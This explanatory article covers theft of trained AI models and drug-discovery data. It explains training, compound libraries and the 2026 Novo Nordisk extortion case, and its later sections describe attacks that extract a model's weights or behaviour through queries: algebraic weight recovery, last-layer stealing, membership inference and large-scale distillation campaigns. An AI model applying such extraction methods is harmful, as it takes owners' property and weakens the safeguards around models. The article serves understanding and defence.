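# Theft of trained AI models and proprietary drug-discovery data

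## Trained models, compound libraries and how each can be stolen

Drug companies and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) hold much of their most valuable property as computer files. An AI developer's files include trained models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data. A drug company's files include records of molecules and their laboratory test results and, increasingly, models fitted to those records. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft for months and cannot be sure of getting the copy back. In June 2026, attackers claimed to hold 33 trained models and 75 datasets belonging to the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, according to Information Age's *Ozempic maker Novo Nordisk hit with US$25m ransom*.

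Companies protect most of this property as trade secrets. A trade secret is generally information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, though national laws add their own tests. A patent gives protection in exchange for publication. That suits a finished drug but not a table of failed molecules or a file of numbers from inside a model, so companies keep those secret.

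### How training turns data into weights

A trained model is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers in it. Those numbers are the weights. They usually start out random, and the model's output is then noise. Training repeats one small cycle, often millions of times. The training program feeds in a batch of examples, compares the model's output with the right answers and condenses the error into a single number, the loss *L*. For each weight *w* it works out how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

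new *w* = old *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η*, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. More computing power allows more cycles and more weights. The data determine which way the weights move, and so what the finished model can do.

RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed 32 experts on how to secure weights, describes them as the product of everything spent on training, including data, computing and improvements in method. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids that expense but still needs enough computing to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the architecture, the arrangement of operations into which the weights fit, though an expert might be able to infer it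 from the weights.

Engineers save the weights at intervals during training in case a machine fails or a later stage goes wrong. Each saved file is a checkpoint, and the last one is normally the model that goes into use. Earlier checkpoints can also be useful to a thief. Many store the running averages that the training method relies on, which makes it easy to resume training where the owner stopped and continue with different data. A checkpoint saved before the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests will lack those refusals.

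A thief who has the training dataset can train a larger or newer kind of model, or look up individual records. Pipeline code turns raw records into training examples by converting units, merging repeated measurements and removing faulty runs. Without it, a stolen dataset built up over decades on changing equipment can be hard to use. Training logs list the settings of each run and the loss it reached, so a rival can avoid repeating the unsuccessful ones. Code and logs contain what the field calls algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that improve AI systems, as distinct from the weights. They take up little space, and RAND notes that an architecture can leave a company "in the mind of an engineer".

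RAND concentrates on weights partly because developers of language models often scrape their training data from public sources or buy it from aggregators, so they never had exclusive control of it. Drug companies are more likely to have exclusive control of their data. They produce it in their own laboratories, and *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026) reports that it often stays in their own databases.

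### From a target to a candidate

A drug discovery programme usually starts with a target, most often a protein that biologists have linked to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that binds to the target and changes what it does. They begin with the company's compound library, a collection of molecules kept both as physical samples and as a file of structures. A typical screening campaign tests 50,000 to 500,000 compounds, and only large drug companies can screen several million, according to *Artificial intelligence and ultra-high performance computing methods and experiments for drug discovery*. In the test, called an assay, robots add each compound to the purified protein or to living cells, and an instrument measures the effect.

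A compound with a clear effect is a hit. Bassani and Moro (2023) write in *Past, Present, and Future Perspectives on Computer-Aided Drug Design Methodologies* that hits tend to be weak, working at micromolar concentrations, and to act on other proteins too. Chemists therefore make a series, a family of variants of the hit with a common core, and assay each one. A variant that works at nanomolar concentrations, roughly a thousandth as high, and is reasonably selective is called a lead. Further rounds improve its solubility, safety and survival in the body. The compound that the company picks for formal safety studies and human trials is the candidate. Bassani and Moro estimate that the whole path to an approved drug takes up to 14 years and costs more than a billion dollars. They also estimate that one or two of every 10,000 screened molecules get there, so nearly everything in a company's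 assay files concerns molecules that did not become drugs.

These files are compact because chemists can write a molecule as a line of text. The usual notation, SMILES, lists the atoms in the order in which one meets them on a walk through the structure. Aspirin comes out as

`CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`

C and O stand for carbon and oxygen, and the reader supplies the hydrogens. An equals sign is a double bond, and brackets enclose a side branch. The lower-case letters are atoms of a flat, stable ring, with a 1 at each of the two atoms that join to close it. These 21 characters record which atom is bonded to which throughout the molecule. Beside them, a company's database might hold a row like this one, in which everything except the structure is invented:

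| Compound | Structure | Assay | Concentration that halves activity | Harm to liver cells | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-20417 | `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O` | Enzyme T9 | 6.4 micromolar | None up to 100 micromolar | Series stopped: breaks down in blood |

From this row of fewer than 200 characters, a competitor would know that the company has worked on enzyme T9, that this core structure reaches the strength of an ordinary hit, and why the chemists gave it up.

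Whole collections also take up little storage. Ten drug companies took part in MELLODDY, a project that ran from 2019 to 2022 and trained shared models while each company's raw data stayed on its own machines (federated learning). Henderson's *Data sharing and IP in AI drug discovery* puts their combined records at 2.6 billion measurements on more than 21 million molecules. At an assumed 20 bytes per measurement, that is 52 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The public database PubChem held about 263 million results on 4.6 million compounds in March 2024, according to *InertDB as a generative AI-expanded resource of biologically inactive small molecules*. The two sources may count results differently, but the ten firms' private data looks about ten times as large as the main public database.

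Structures alone are much less scarce. The supplier Enamine lists over 38 billion molecules in its REAL database, according to *Targeting ion channels with ultra-large library screening for hit discovery*. But an outsider cannot look up which molecules a company chose to make or what the assays found.

### Models built on the data

Chemical language models design new molecules by processing SMILES text much as a chatbot's model processes sentences. In training, the model receives the beginning of a string and predicts the next symbol (Özçelik, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025, *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design*). After `CC(=O` in the aspirin string, for instance, the right symbol is a closing bracket. The loss is low when the model gives the right symbol a high probability. A trained model can then write new strings symbol by symbol, and most of them describe chemically possible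 molecules.

Such a model needs very little private data to design molecules for a particular target. In *Structural optimization of drug molecules with incrementally trained language models*, Hörmann, Mayer and colleagues (2026) first trained one on 448,265 molecules from the public database ChEMBL, after removing all known ligands (binding molecules) of a family of proteins called PPARs. They then fine-tuned it (continued its training on a small, selected set) using 27 series of molecules that activate one of the PPARs, with 25 to 79 members each. They held back the most potent quarter of every series, trained the model on the rest in steps of rising potency, and counted how many of the withheld molecules appeared among its 30 most probable designs. Training in steps did significantly better than training on the same molecules all at once.

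In a later test, the researchers gave the model every known member of one group of related molecules. Of its 1,024 top-ranked designs, 799 had the core structure the chemists wanted. The researchers made and tested nine of the top ten. The study as a whole produced molecules more potent than the known ones it started from.

The general model is of modest interest to a thief, since anyone can train one from public data. The fine-tuned model is of more interest because its output shows which series the owner is working on. A rival who obtains only a few dozen early molecules with their potencies may have enough data to steer its own model towards better molecules.

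Property predictors estimate how a molecule will behave, such as how well it dissolves, how easily it passes through membranes (permeability), how fast the body breaks it down and whether it is toxic. Chemists group most of these properties under the abbreviation ADMET (absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity). The classic method, called QSAR (quantitative structure–activity relationship), fits a formula that links structural features to measured values, then applies it to molecules that nobody has made yet. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* calls such models "valuable digital assets" but ties their value to the training data, because predictions are reliable only for molecules within the range that the data cover. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* also finds significant difficulties outside that range. A thief who has the training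 set can check where the range ends, but one who steals only the weights may not know and may trust the model where it is wrong.

Models of cell images start from a photograph instead of a structure. The main source of these images is an assay called cell painting. Laboratory staff expose cells to a compound, stain them with six dyes and photograph them in five colour channels to show eight parts of the cell, including the DNA and mitochondria. Software then measures more than a thousand features of each cell, such as size, shape and texture. *A Decade in a Systematic Review* (Seal, Trapotsi and colleagues, 2024) reports a recommendation of about 2,500 cells per well (one small dish on a test plate), so a single well can give 2.5 million numbers. Models trained on these profiles group compounds that change cells in similar ways, and predict how a new compound works or whether it is toxic.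 However, in a test of 54 cancer drugs on ovarian cancer cells, *Cell Painting Identifies Phenotypic Clusters Associated with Anticancer Drug Responses* found that drugs with the same mechanism were not always grouped together.

The size of a theft is a poor guide to its seriousness, because images take up so much space. The Novo Nordisk attackers claimed to have taken 494 gigabytes of cell painting images, according to TechRepublic's *Ozempic Maker Novo Nordisk Confirms Security Incident After $25M Hacker Demand*. On the estimate above, the assay results of all ten MELLODDY companies would take up about a tenth of that. Models vary just as widely in size. The weights of leading general-purpose models run to terabytes, which RAND expects to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. A chemical language model with ten million weights, at four bytes each, takes up 40 megabytes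 and could be sent as a few email attachments.

### Four routes of loss

Intrusion from outside is the route that gets news coverage. An attacker gets in with a stolen password or access key, or through a software flaw, then finds the files and copies them out, which is called exfiltration. Research teams keep code, data and models in online services designed for sharing, so one key can give an attacker access to a lot of material.

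Insiders such as employees and contractors can steal data by copying files they are allowed to open, and the theft may differ from normal work only in where the copy goes. Model weights are easier to protect from insiders than compound data. As RAND points out, most people who use a model never need to read the whole weights file, so a company can give them an interface that returns only answers. Medicinal chemists, however, cannot do their jobs without seeing structures and assay results.

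A third party can also extract information from a model without access to its files, by sending it many queries and studying the answers. Model extraction uses the answers to reconstruct the model's behaviour or its weights. Membership inference uses them to test whether a given item, such as a molecule, was in the training data. These attacks are possible only where the owner lets outsiders use the model.

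Partners and suppliers receive the assets with permission. Contract laboratories make the compounds, software firms host the databases, and AI companies train models on the data. A partner may leak what it holds or use it for more than the agreement allows. Henderson describes a case of the second problem, in which an AI company trains a model on one client's assay data, then licenses it for work on another client's target, and the parties dispute who owns the improvements. The model, the data and the resulting molecule can each have a different owner. Companies are also wary of indirect disclosure. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* reports that the MELLODDY partners treated even the fact that one firm's compounds resembled another's as sensitive.

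The best-known leaks of general-purpose models happened the same way. RAND counts at least one clear case, and perhaps a second, in which a then-leading model leaked and could not be recovered. It cites Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Meta's model appeared online soon after the company began sending it to approved researchers. Mistral's model was leaked by an employee of an early customer.

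The routes overlap in practice, as when an outsider logs in with a supplier's password, but it helps to distinguish them because each calls for a different defence. For example, encryption does little to stop an employee who is authorised to decrypt the data, and a contract does not stop a burglar.

### Neighbouring problems

A customer who pays for access to a chemical model and uses it to design a poison has misused the model but not stolen it. RAND's study excludes such misuse of legitimate access. Theft makes misuse harder to stop, however, because the owner can neither monitor nor cut off the use of a stolen copy.

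Writers and artists who object that a developer trained a model on their work without permission are making another kind of complaint. They accuse the developer of taking their work, and the model's weights never leave the developer's machines.

The theft of research files often also compromises patient privacy. *Novo Nordisk Clinical Trial Data Targeted in Data Attack* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that Novo Nordisk said its 2026 incident exposed information about trial participants under ID codes, without names, and that it did not think outsiders could identify anyone from it. The theft of such records can hurt patients even if no competitor wants them, whereas the theft of a compound library, which contains no patient data, hurts only the company.

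### Two hard cases

Suppose a chemist leaves for a competitor and takes no files, but remembers that one series damaged liver cells whatever the team changed. The fact was expensive to learn, rivals do not know it and the employer kept it quiet, so it fits the basic definition of a trade secret. Failures like this have practical value. *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction* describes how chemists used failed experiments to improve models that predict whether a reaction will work, and Amsen reports that drug-discovery models need more data of the same kind. The case belongs with the insider route, but because no files were taken, security logs will not show a loss, and the chemist remembers the conclusion without most of the data behind it. The chemist can warn a new employer off the series in a sentence, but could hardly write out sixty structures with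 their potencies, and without those nobody can train a model. Whether even the warning is lawful depends on the employment contract and on how the law separates an employer's secrets from the general skill that people take from job to job.

Suppose a company trains a model on a partner's assay data under a valid agreement, and the partner later ends the agreement and withdraws the data. The company can delete its copy of the records, but this does not reverse the changes that training made to the model's weights. If the agreement let the company keep models made from the data, it may go on using this one. If not, continued use exceeds what the agreement allowed and falls under the partner route, even though every file changed hands lawfully.

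Retraining without the withdrawn records is the obvious remedy, but the PPAR experiment suggests that many other records might have to be removed too. Hörmann and colleagues' original dataset contained 3,663 molecules with recorded activity on PPARs. To be confident that their model had not already learned about such ligands, they also removed all similar molecules, bringing the total to 47,791, or 13 times as many. A company that deletes only its partner's records before retraining may therefore find that the new model has learned much of the same information from similar molecules in other sources. If those sources are public, the partner will find it hard to argue that the information was ever its secret.

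## The 2026 theft from Novo Nordisk

In 2026 intruders broke into computer systems at Novo Nordisk, maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and copied files. The company has confirmed the break-in and the copying, but its announcements do not mention AI models. The claims about models come from the attackers. FulcrumSec, an extortion group, says it took more than 30 models and about a terabyte of AI files. Another attacker, who uses the name TheUSERS007, claims a separate break-in. Some reports credit FulcrumSec with a smaller set of AI files that appears to come from the break-in TheUSERS007 claims.

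### From entry to disclosure

FulcrumSec surfaced in the autumn of 2025. *FulcrumSec Targets Novo Nordisk, Leaks Clinical and Research Data* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the group copies a company's data and demands money not to publish it but, unlike ransomware groups, does not lock the victim's machines.

FulcrumSec gave its account of the break-in to DataBreaches.net, a blog that covers data theft, which published it in *FulcrumSec Leaks Novo Nordisk Data After $25M Demand Goes Unpaid* (2026). The group said it got in during March using an access token for Novo Nordisk's code on GitHub, which it had found exposed on an obscure company website. It said the code contained more passwords and keys, which it used to move between systems for about two and a half months. It claimed to have reached the company's CDD Vault, a commercial database where laboratories keep chemical structures and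 assay results, and to have entered its accounts on Hugging Face, an online service where developers store and share models and datasets.

According to The HIPAA Journal's *Hackers Claim Responsibility for Novo Nordisk Cyberattack* (2026), FulcrumSec says the company's security staff detected the group on GitHub after about two weeks and in a Microsoft cloud environment after about three. FulcrumSec says nobody noticed it on Hugging Face, where the models were, until it wrote to the company. If so, Novo Nordisk found part of the intrusion in the spring but missed the part involving its models. The company declined to give DataBreaches.net any further information, so this account has no second source.

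FulcrumSec says it first wrote to company executives around 1 June. It described the exchange that followed to Reuters, whose story The Straits Times ran as *Novo Nordisk hack claims $32m extortion attempt* (2026). Someone replied on 3 June from an anonymous email address and asked for specific files that only the company would know about. FulcrumSec took this as proof that it was dealing with Novo Nordisk. It demanded US$25 million (the headline gives the amount in Singapore dollars).

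On 11 June Novo Nordisk (2026) announced "unauthorised access to a limited number of internal IT systems" and said that someone had copied "certain non-public data, including personal data". It said it had brought in outside investigators, taken some systems offline and contacted the authorities, and that its core business was running normally. This wording does not rule out the theft of research files, but the company named none. It also did not say who had got in or exactly when, as B.T.'s *Hackergruppe påstår at stå bag angreb mod Novo Nordisk* (2026) pointed out. Novo Nordisk has confirmed an intrusion but not FulcrumSec's description of it.

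### The June release

FulcrumSec says Novo Nordisk stopped answering on the day of the announcement and later told the group it would not pay. On 16 June the group published 264 gigabytes, about a fifth of the 1.3 terabytes it claimed to hold, with a message of some 3,500 words. A spokesperson told Information Age that Novo Nordisk was aware of claims that data from its systems was online, but did not say whether the data was genuine.

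The group said it had offered not to publish the personal details of 46,843 Danish physicians and 506,007 clinical trial investigators if the company gave it a final answer, and that it kept to that offer. It also withheld the records of about 11,500 trial participants and data on factory control systems, describing this decision as harm reduction.

Most of the AI files stayed back too, although they made up most of the haul. According to Information Age, FulcrumSec put the 33 models and 75 datasets at 1.06 of the 1.3 terabytes. It published three of the models as samples:

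- a chemical language model
- a foundation model for cell images, meaning a general model that its owner can adapt to several tasks
- a model for "chemical-peptide multi-task representation", which FulcrumSec said was built for Novo Nordisk's internal data.

The last of these probably turns each molecule into a list of numbers and predicts several properties from it. Peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, are a natural subject for Novo Nordisk because semaglutide, the active ingredient of Ozempic and Wegovy, is a modified peptide. The company also plausibly had models worth taking. Paganini notes that it has backed Denmark's first AI supercomputer. According to Startmag's *What do hackers want from Novo Nordisk?*, it also recently announced a collaboration with OpenAI that includes drug discovery.

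FulcrumSec admitted that "99% of what these models are capable of is over our heads." It expected to need outside experts to find out how much competitors would want the weights.

Judging by the claimed file sizes, the models are probably fairly small and specialised. Cell painting images account for 494 gigabytes, which leaves about 566 gigabytes of AI files. If the 33 models filled all of that space, they would average 17 gigabytes each, far below the terabytes of a leading general-purpose model.

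FulcrumSec also claimed to have taken data on more than 41,000 proprietary compounds, including their structures, according to The HIPAA Journal. At 200 characters each, the structures would take up only about 8 megabytes. That is a small number of compounds for a large drug company, as the ten firms in the MELLODDY project had records on more than two million molecules each, on average. If the claim is true, either the group got only part of Novo Nordisk's collection or the company, whose main drugs are peptides, has a small one.

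### Stage 2

FulcrumSec later published most of the AI files in a release it called Stage 2. The release was about 1.05 terabytes and included 30 models, 70 datasets and about half a terabyte of cell images, according to Paubox, a healthcare email company relaying reporting by GovInfoSecurity.

These counts are lower than Information Age's 33 and 75, but that does not mean the haul had shrunk. TechRepublic had already quoted BankInfoSecurity's figures of 30 models and 70 datasets on 17 June, and The HIPAA Journal reported over 30 models and 73 datasets. The simplest explanation is that the outlets rounded the same list differently. Subtracting the three samples from 33 also gives 30, but that would not explain why outlets were already using 30 for the whole haul in June. BankInfoSecurity and GovInfoSecurity have the same publisher, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

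In June the group had said it was exploring private sales. With Stage 2 it claimed "a good deal of interest" from Chinese buyers, but said it would rather publish the files than help a laboratory in Suzhou, a centre of the Chinese drug industry, save ten years of research for a few million dollars.

This explanation is not convincing. A laboratory in Suzhou can download a public release as easily as anyone else, for free. In June, before it mentioned any Chinese interest, FulcrumSec had already told Reuters that it would rather publish than sell because publication was "a more effective deterrent" to future victims who might refuse to pay. The group may also not have been offered enough money. It is the only source for the Chinese interest and has not named a buyer.

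The theft has had no obvious effect on the company's sales. Novo Nordisk raised its outlook for the year in its half-year report, published on 4 August 2026, because it expected to sell more of its GLP-1 drugs, which include Ozempic and Wegovy. However, a one-year forecast for drugs already on the market would not reflect the loss of early research.

### Confirmed facts and open claims

Novo Nordisk's public statements cover much less ground than FulcrumSec's.

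| Subject | Novo Nordisk confirmed | FulcrumSec claimed | Nobody has verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Access to a limited number of internal systems | Entry in March, about two and a half months inside | Who got in, how, and for how long |
| Volume | "Certain non-public data" | 1.3 terabytes in more than 700,000 files | The total |
| Models and datasets | Nothing | 33 models and 75 datasets, 1.06 terabytes (30 and 70 in other reports) | Whether they are genuine, and how many are the company's own work |
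| Cell images | Nothing | 494 gigabytes, all proprietary | Whether the images are private |
| Drug research | Nothing beyond trial data | Over 41,000 compounds, five undisclosed drug programmes, one major drug's manufacturing recipe | Whether the files are complete and current |
| Trial participants | Some records under ID codes | About 11,500 people | The number |
| Doctors and staff | Contact details of some healthcare professionals | Over 500,000 trial investigators, 163,000 employee records | The numbers |
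| Ransom | Nothing | $25 million, refused | What the two sides said to each other |

The two accounts agree most closely on the trial participants. Both describe a fairly small set of records without names. DataBreaches.net adds that about 11,000 of the 11,500 people were in one trial, SELECT, which tested whether semaglutide prevents heart attacks and strokes. It also warns that anyone who later stole the key linking codes to names could identify the participants. This agreement makes it more likely that FulcrumSec is the intruder the company found, but it isn't evidence about the models.

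### How far to believe FulcrumSec

As an extortion group, FulcrumSec has good reasons to exaggerate. It leaves its victims' machines running, so it can only charge them for keeping the stolen files private, and it can charge more if the files look more damaging. If a victim refuses to pay, the group can use the same claims to attract buyers and warn the next victim. Penligent's *Novo Nordisk Data Breach, Pharma AI Security Just Got Real*, a security vendor's blog post, points out that victims also tend to limit what they say until their investigators and lawyers have finished. Novo Nordisk's silence about its models therefore does not mean that they are safe.

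FulcrumSec's proof is better evidence that it had access to Novo Nordisk's systems than that the files it took are valuable. Arghire's *Cybercrime Group Claims Novo Nordisk Hack* reports that the group supplied a list of over 700,000 files and correspondence with the company that included stolen credentials. If the credentials were real, the group had been inside. But a list gives only the names and sizes of files, and a file in a company's Hugging Face account may be a copy of a public model, since research teams often store such copies beside their own models. Cell painting images may also come from large public collections. A thief who doesn't understand most of what the models do would struggle to tell which of them are original.

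FulcrumSec's account is inconsistent in places. The group said that Novo Nordisk "engaged with us for several weeks" until 11 June, but by its own dates the first reply came on 3 June, eight days earlier. It also told DataBreaches.net that it had finished copying long before the company changed any passwords, and that it found the CDD Vault after the company knew about the breach. If it copied compound data from the vault, both statements can be true only if Novo Nordisk knew of the breach for some time before changing any passwords. These inconsistencies are a reason not to rely on the group for details, although they do not directly concern the AI files.

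The group's record makes its claims more credible. Thomas Willkan, head of research at the cybersecurity firm Lab-1, has followed it closely and told Reuters that it is "usually quite legit in terms of both their capabilities and also their claims". A group that makes its living from repeated extortion has a commercial reason to be truthful, because it loses its leverage if victims learn that its threats are empty.

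However, Willkan was describing the group in general, not these models. The group's earlier thefts were also easier to describe accurately, because anyone can recognise material such as a customer list. Paubox mentions customer information and internal messages from the electronics distributor Avnet, and employee and customer data from the company youX. Paganini reports that 21 of the 25 victims the group claimed in 2026 were mid-tier targets that it listed in a single batch in April.

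It is therefore reasonable to believe that FulcrumSec took a large number of files from Novo Nordisk, probably including some models, but it is much less certain that these are what FulcrumSec says they are. Reuters could not immediately verify the files from June. As of early December, nobody appears to have published an independent examination of the released models.

Someone with the files could in principle load the weights, check whether each model does what its name suggests, and compare it with public models to rule out a copy of one. The compound structures allow a stronger test. If molecules on the list that were unpublished in June 2026 later appear in Novo Nordisk's patents, the list is very likely genuine. But outsiders who handle stolen files take a legal risk. Novo Nordisk could check the files against its own, though it has little reason to publish the result.

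### TheUSERS007 and the NovoPert checkpoint

DataBreaches.net also heard from TheUSERS007, which may be a person or a group. The HIPAA Journal, citing the blog, says this attacker claimed to have broken in between 5 and 7 June and demanded $50 million, which Novo Nordisk did not pay. On those dates the company was already in contact with FulcrumSec but had not yet announced anything.

TheUSERS007 said it used "venomware", which it described as a self-learning AI engine for extracting intellectual property. There is no public evidence that such a tool exists, and Startmag notes that the attacker gave no independently verifiable details of what it took. Novo Nordisk has not confirmed another intrusion. FulcrumSec, which had no obvious reason to help a competitor, suggested the claim might be real. Another intruder is at least plausible, since a search by the site Ransomnews, cited by Paganini,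 found 211 sets of Novo Nordisk employees' login details in the logs of password-stealing malware.

Reports differ over which attacker took the files of an internal tool called NovoPert. Paganini attributes them to FulcrumSec and gives this inventory:

- a 16.7-gigabyte checkpoint of a model that reportedly handles text, images and transcriptomic data (measurements of which genes are active in a cell)
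- about 407 megabytes of biological and chemical training data
- about 50 megabytes of source code
- complete logs of 113 training runs
- about 53 gigabytes of container images, which are packaged copies of the software that a program needs in order to run.

The evidence points to TheUSERS007 instead. On 15 June VX-Underground, a site that collects malware for researchers, reported that an unnamed hacker had compromised Novo Nordisk. FulcrumSec said its own attack was separate, according to the Reuters story in The Straits Times. Techleakszone's *Novo Nordisk Confirms Security Breach Amid Rising Cyber Threats to Healthcare Sector* preserves what appears to be VX-Underground's post, which lists the same checkpoint, dataset, training logs and container images without naming an attacker.

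Two other reports fit this reading. pharmaphorum's *Hacking ring seeks to extort Novo Nordisk after cyberattack* describes the theft TheUSERS007 claimed as focused on AI assets, and Information Age describes it as smaller than FulcrumSec's. The NovoPert files total about 70 gigabytes, compared with FulcrumSec's 1.3 terabytes. But none of these outlets explicitly says that TheUSERS007 holds the NovoPert files, and techleakszone is a weak source that reposts other people's material. The attribution is an inference, but it is better supported than Paganini's.

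If the NovoPert files come from TheUSERS007, they are not part of FulcrumSec's Stage 2 release, and it is unclear whether anyone has published or sold them. They could also be more useful than their size suggests, because the NovoPert list covers one project from end to end, whereas FulcrumSec claims to have many models and a large number of images. A rival with the checkpoint, data, code and logs could continue training the model as well as run it. Nobody has independently checked the files, but Ransomnews, a commentator quoted by Paganini, wrote that if even part of the list is genuine, it amounts to the theft of "a drug-discovery research programme".

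### Other attacks on drug companies in 2026

There have been no comparable reports about models from the other attacks of 2026. In December a group calling itself Inception claimed to have taken data from the Swiss drug maker Roche and threatened to publish it. pharmaphorum's *Roche hit by cyberattack, with hackers seeking ransom* (2026) puts the amount at around 169 gigabytes, with data about patients, employees, medical staff and partner organisations, and mentions no research data or models. The article states that Roche confirmed the attack, but the company statement it quotes says only that Roche was "aware of reports concerning a potential cybersecurity incident" and had activated its response procedures.

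pharmaphorum also lists AstraZeneca and Amgen among the drug companies that attackers targeted during the year, but does not say what was in the stolen data. Neither case can count as a theft of research on that basis. The same list includes UK Biobank, a British research database that holds volunteers' health and genetic information, in connection with patient data offered for sale in China. That is research data, but it does not belong to a drug company and scientists around the world can apply to use it. The article mentions speculation that some of the year's attacks were state espionage aimed at intellectual property, without tying this to a particular company.

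Two suppliers to the industry suffered other kinds of attack. Fierce Pharma's *Novo security breach claimed by hacking groups seeking multi-million-dollar ransoms* says that West Pharmaceutical Services, which makes packaging for injectable drugs, reported a ransomware attack in May, but does not mention any stolen research. In March, a pro-Iranian group wiped about 200,000 systems at the medical device maker Stryker and took 50 terabytes of data, nearly 40 times what FulcrumSec claims to have taken from Novo Nordisk. Fierce Pharma does not say what the data was. It describes the attack as apparent retaliation for American and Israeli strikes on Iran.

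## Copying a model or its training compounds through queries

The attackers in the Novo Nordisk case say they copied files. An outsider who can only query a model may still be able to copy its weights or its behaviour, or learn about its training data. These three attacks differ in how much work they take and in what the owner loses, but writers sometimes conflate them. For example, *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technologies for AI, mentions recovering a model's parameters under the heading of attacks that reconstruct training data.

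### Solving for the weights

School algebra is enough to recover the weights of the simplest models. Suppose a company offers a solubility predictor that uses only two features of a molecule, its number of rings and its number of hydroxyl groups (an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen):

score = *b* + *w*₁ × rings + *w*₂ × hydroxyls

An outsider knows the features but not the three numbers *b*, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and submits three molecules. The scores here are invented.

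| Molecule | Rings | Hydroxyls | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexane | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Cyclohexane | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Hexanol | 0 | 1 | 3.2 |

Hexane gives *b* = 2.0 directly. Cyclohexane has one more ring than hexane and scores 0.5 less, so *w*₁ = −0.5. By the same reasoning, hexanol gives *w*₂ = 1.2. The outsider has the entire model and can calculate that cyclohexanol, with one ring and one hydroxyl, will score 2.7.

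A linear model with *n* inputs and an intercept has *n* + 1 unknowns. Each answer supplies one equation, so *n* + 1 queries are enough if none repeats information from the others. Pentane would have been a wasted query because it has the same features as hexane. Finding suitable molecules is harder when the model uses thousands of features, since a chemical service accepts real structures, not arbitrary lists of numbers.

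Tramèr and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that this kind of extraction worked on commercial prediction services. Many such services return a probability *p* instead of a plain score. In logistic regression, a common type of model, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) is a linear formula like the one above, so the same algebra applies.

Large neural networks are much harder to solve. They apply a non-linear step between layers, so the unknown weights no longer appear in a simple sum. There may be billions of these weights, and a chat service returns words instead of precise numbers. But the last layer of a language model is usually linear. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) used this linearity to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20. They did not recover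 the remaining layers, which hold most of what a model has learned.

Cryptographers have had more success copying small networks. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez et al., 2024) describes a method that took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer to complete a previously infeasible step in extracting an image classifier with about 1.2 million weights. Some chemical models are not much larger. However, the method needs very precise answers to freely chosen numerical inputs, and a service that accepts only molecules does not allow such inputs.

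A thief who recovers a linear predictor can make the owner's predictions but does not get the training compounds. Some companies share models in this form on purpose. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* describes Flame, software that can export a model as little more than its coefficients and scaling figures, in a file that its developers say "contains no trace of the training series". The file omits the compounds' structures, but that does not rule out membership inference, because the coefficients still depend on the training compounds and the attack needs only the model's outputs.

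### Imitation by distillation

A competitor who wants the abilities of a large model usually imitates it instead of solving for its weights. Distillation trains one model, the student, in the ordinary way, but uses the outputs of another model, the teacher, as the right answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Current disputes are about companies that distil a rival's model without permission.

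People who copy models particularly want reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before it answers, because the model they are training can learn to copy each step. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that researchers at Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's service that let them move reasoning traces between models, which could make distillation (training one model on another's outputs) cheaper.

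OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled its models, but gave no figures. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

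In June Anthropic accused a fourth company. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports that it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. A longer account followed in September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which gave these figures:

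| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The daily averages are calculated from the other columns. DeepSeek's average is well above Moonshot's, although its total is smaller. The June and September counts for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added together. Not every exchange represents a copied answer, since Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. In the same report, Anthropic accuses SenseTime of buying other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of setting up a resale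 service through a shell company to collect such conversations.

Anthropic says it identified the companies in the February case from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It published a summary but not the records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. US government agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in an advisory on 8 September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The article points out that none of these disclosures shows how much Chinese AI development overall depends on distillation.

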